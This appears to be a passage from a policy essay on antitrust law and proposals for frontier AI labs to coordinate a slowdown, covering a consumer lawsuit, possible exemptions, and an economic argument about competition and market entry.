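In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since it is legal for a lab to slow down on its own.

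On 3 September, five state legislators called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Negotiating such a framework is roughly what the consumers object to, and the legislators' statement does not protect the labs from federal antitrust law.

Rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, which is legally safer than agreeing to slow down themselves because complying with a law doesn't require an agreement between them. For joint research, a 1993 statute requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits and limits the damages it can face if it notifies the authorities. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for one a ruse and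 propose other ways to hold safety talks. A narrow exemption that covered tests and safeguards, but not prices or release dates, would address much of the concern about collusion. However, it wouldn't cover the coordinated slowdown that Amodei considers necessary.

### The case for more competition

Corrigan thinks the government should make entry easier. He wants more competition among suppliers of computing power, a fairer chance for small developers, and open access to the app stores and other channels through which customers find AI products. He worries that a few companies with nearly identical models will have the same blind spots. Small firms try new things more often than large ones, which tend to improve what they already sell. American labs had spent years building ever larger models when DeepSeek surprised them with a more efficient approach.

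Much of this concerns variety and resilience, which the theorem for identical products leaves out. Corrigan also acknowledges research suggesting that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because firms have less money to invest and rivals copy them faster. He doesn't say which side of that point AI is on.

Cheaper computing would usually help even if there are already too many labs. If the fixed cost in the Cournot example halved, ten firms would enter instead of seven, but total surplus would rise from 0.383 to 0.418, close to the level under the best limit on entry. This assumes that the computing takes fewer resources to supply. Buyers would gain even if it didn't, but if half of the original cost was profit for suppliers, and competition among them merely eliminated it, the three extra firms would lower total surplus from 0.438 to 0.418.

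Antitrust authorities treat entry as good partly because they judge markets mostly by how buyers fare. Entry lowers prices, so authorities can welcome it without knowing any firm's costs. American regulators may even allow a merger if they expect new competitors to enter soon enough, and be strong enough, to keep prices down. Authorities also have good reason to distrust established firms that ask for protection.

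The theorem shows that a newcomer's profit is poor evidence that society as a whole gains from its entry, though buyers may still gain. Mankiw and Whinston also pointed out that removing an artificial barrier to entry could lower total surplus. An authority that took this seriously would count the research costs saved by a merger between two labs as a benefit, even if shareholders kept all of the money. American authorities count such savings only if they reach customers. Canada let companies defend a merger by showing that the savings outweighed the harm to competition, until it repealed that defence in 2023.
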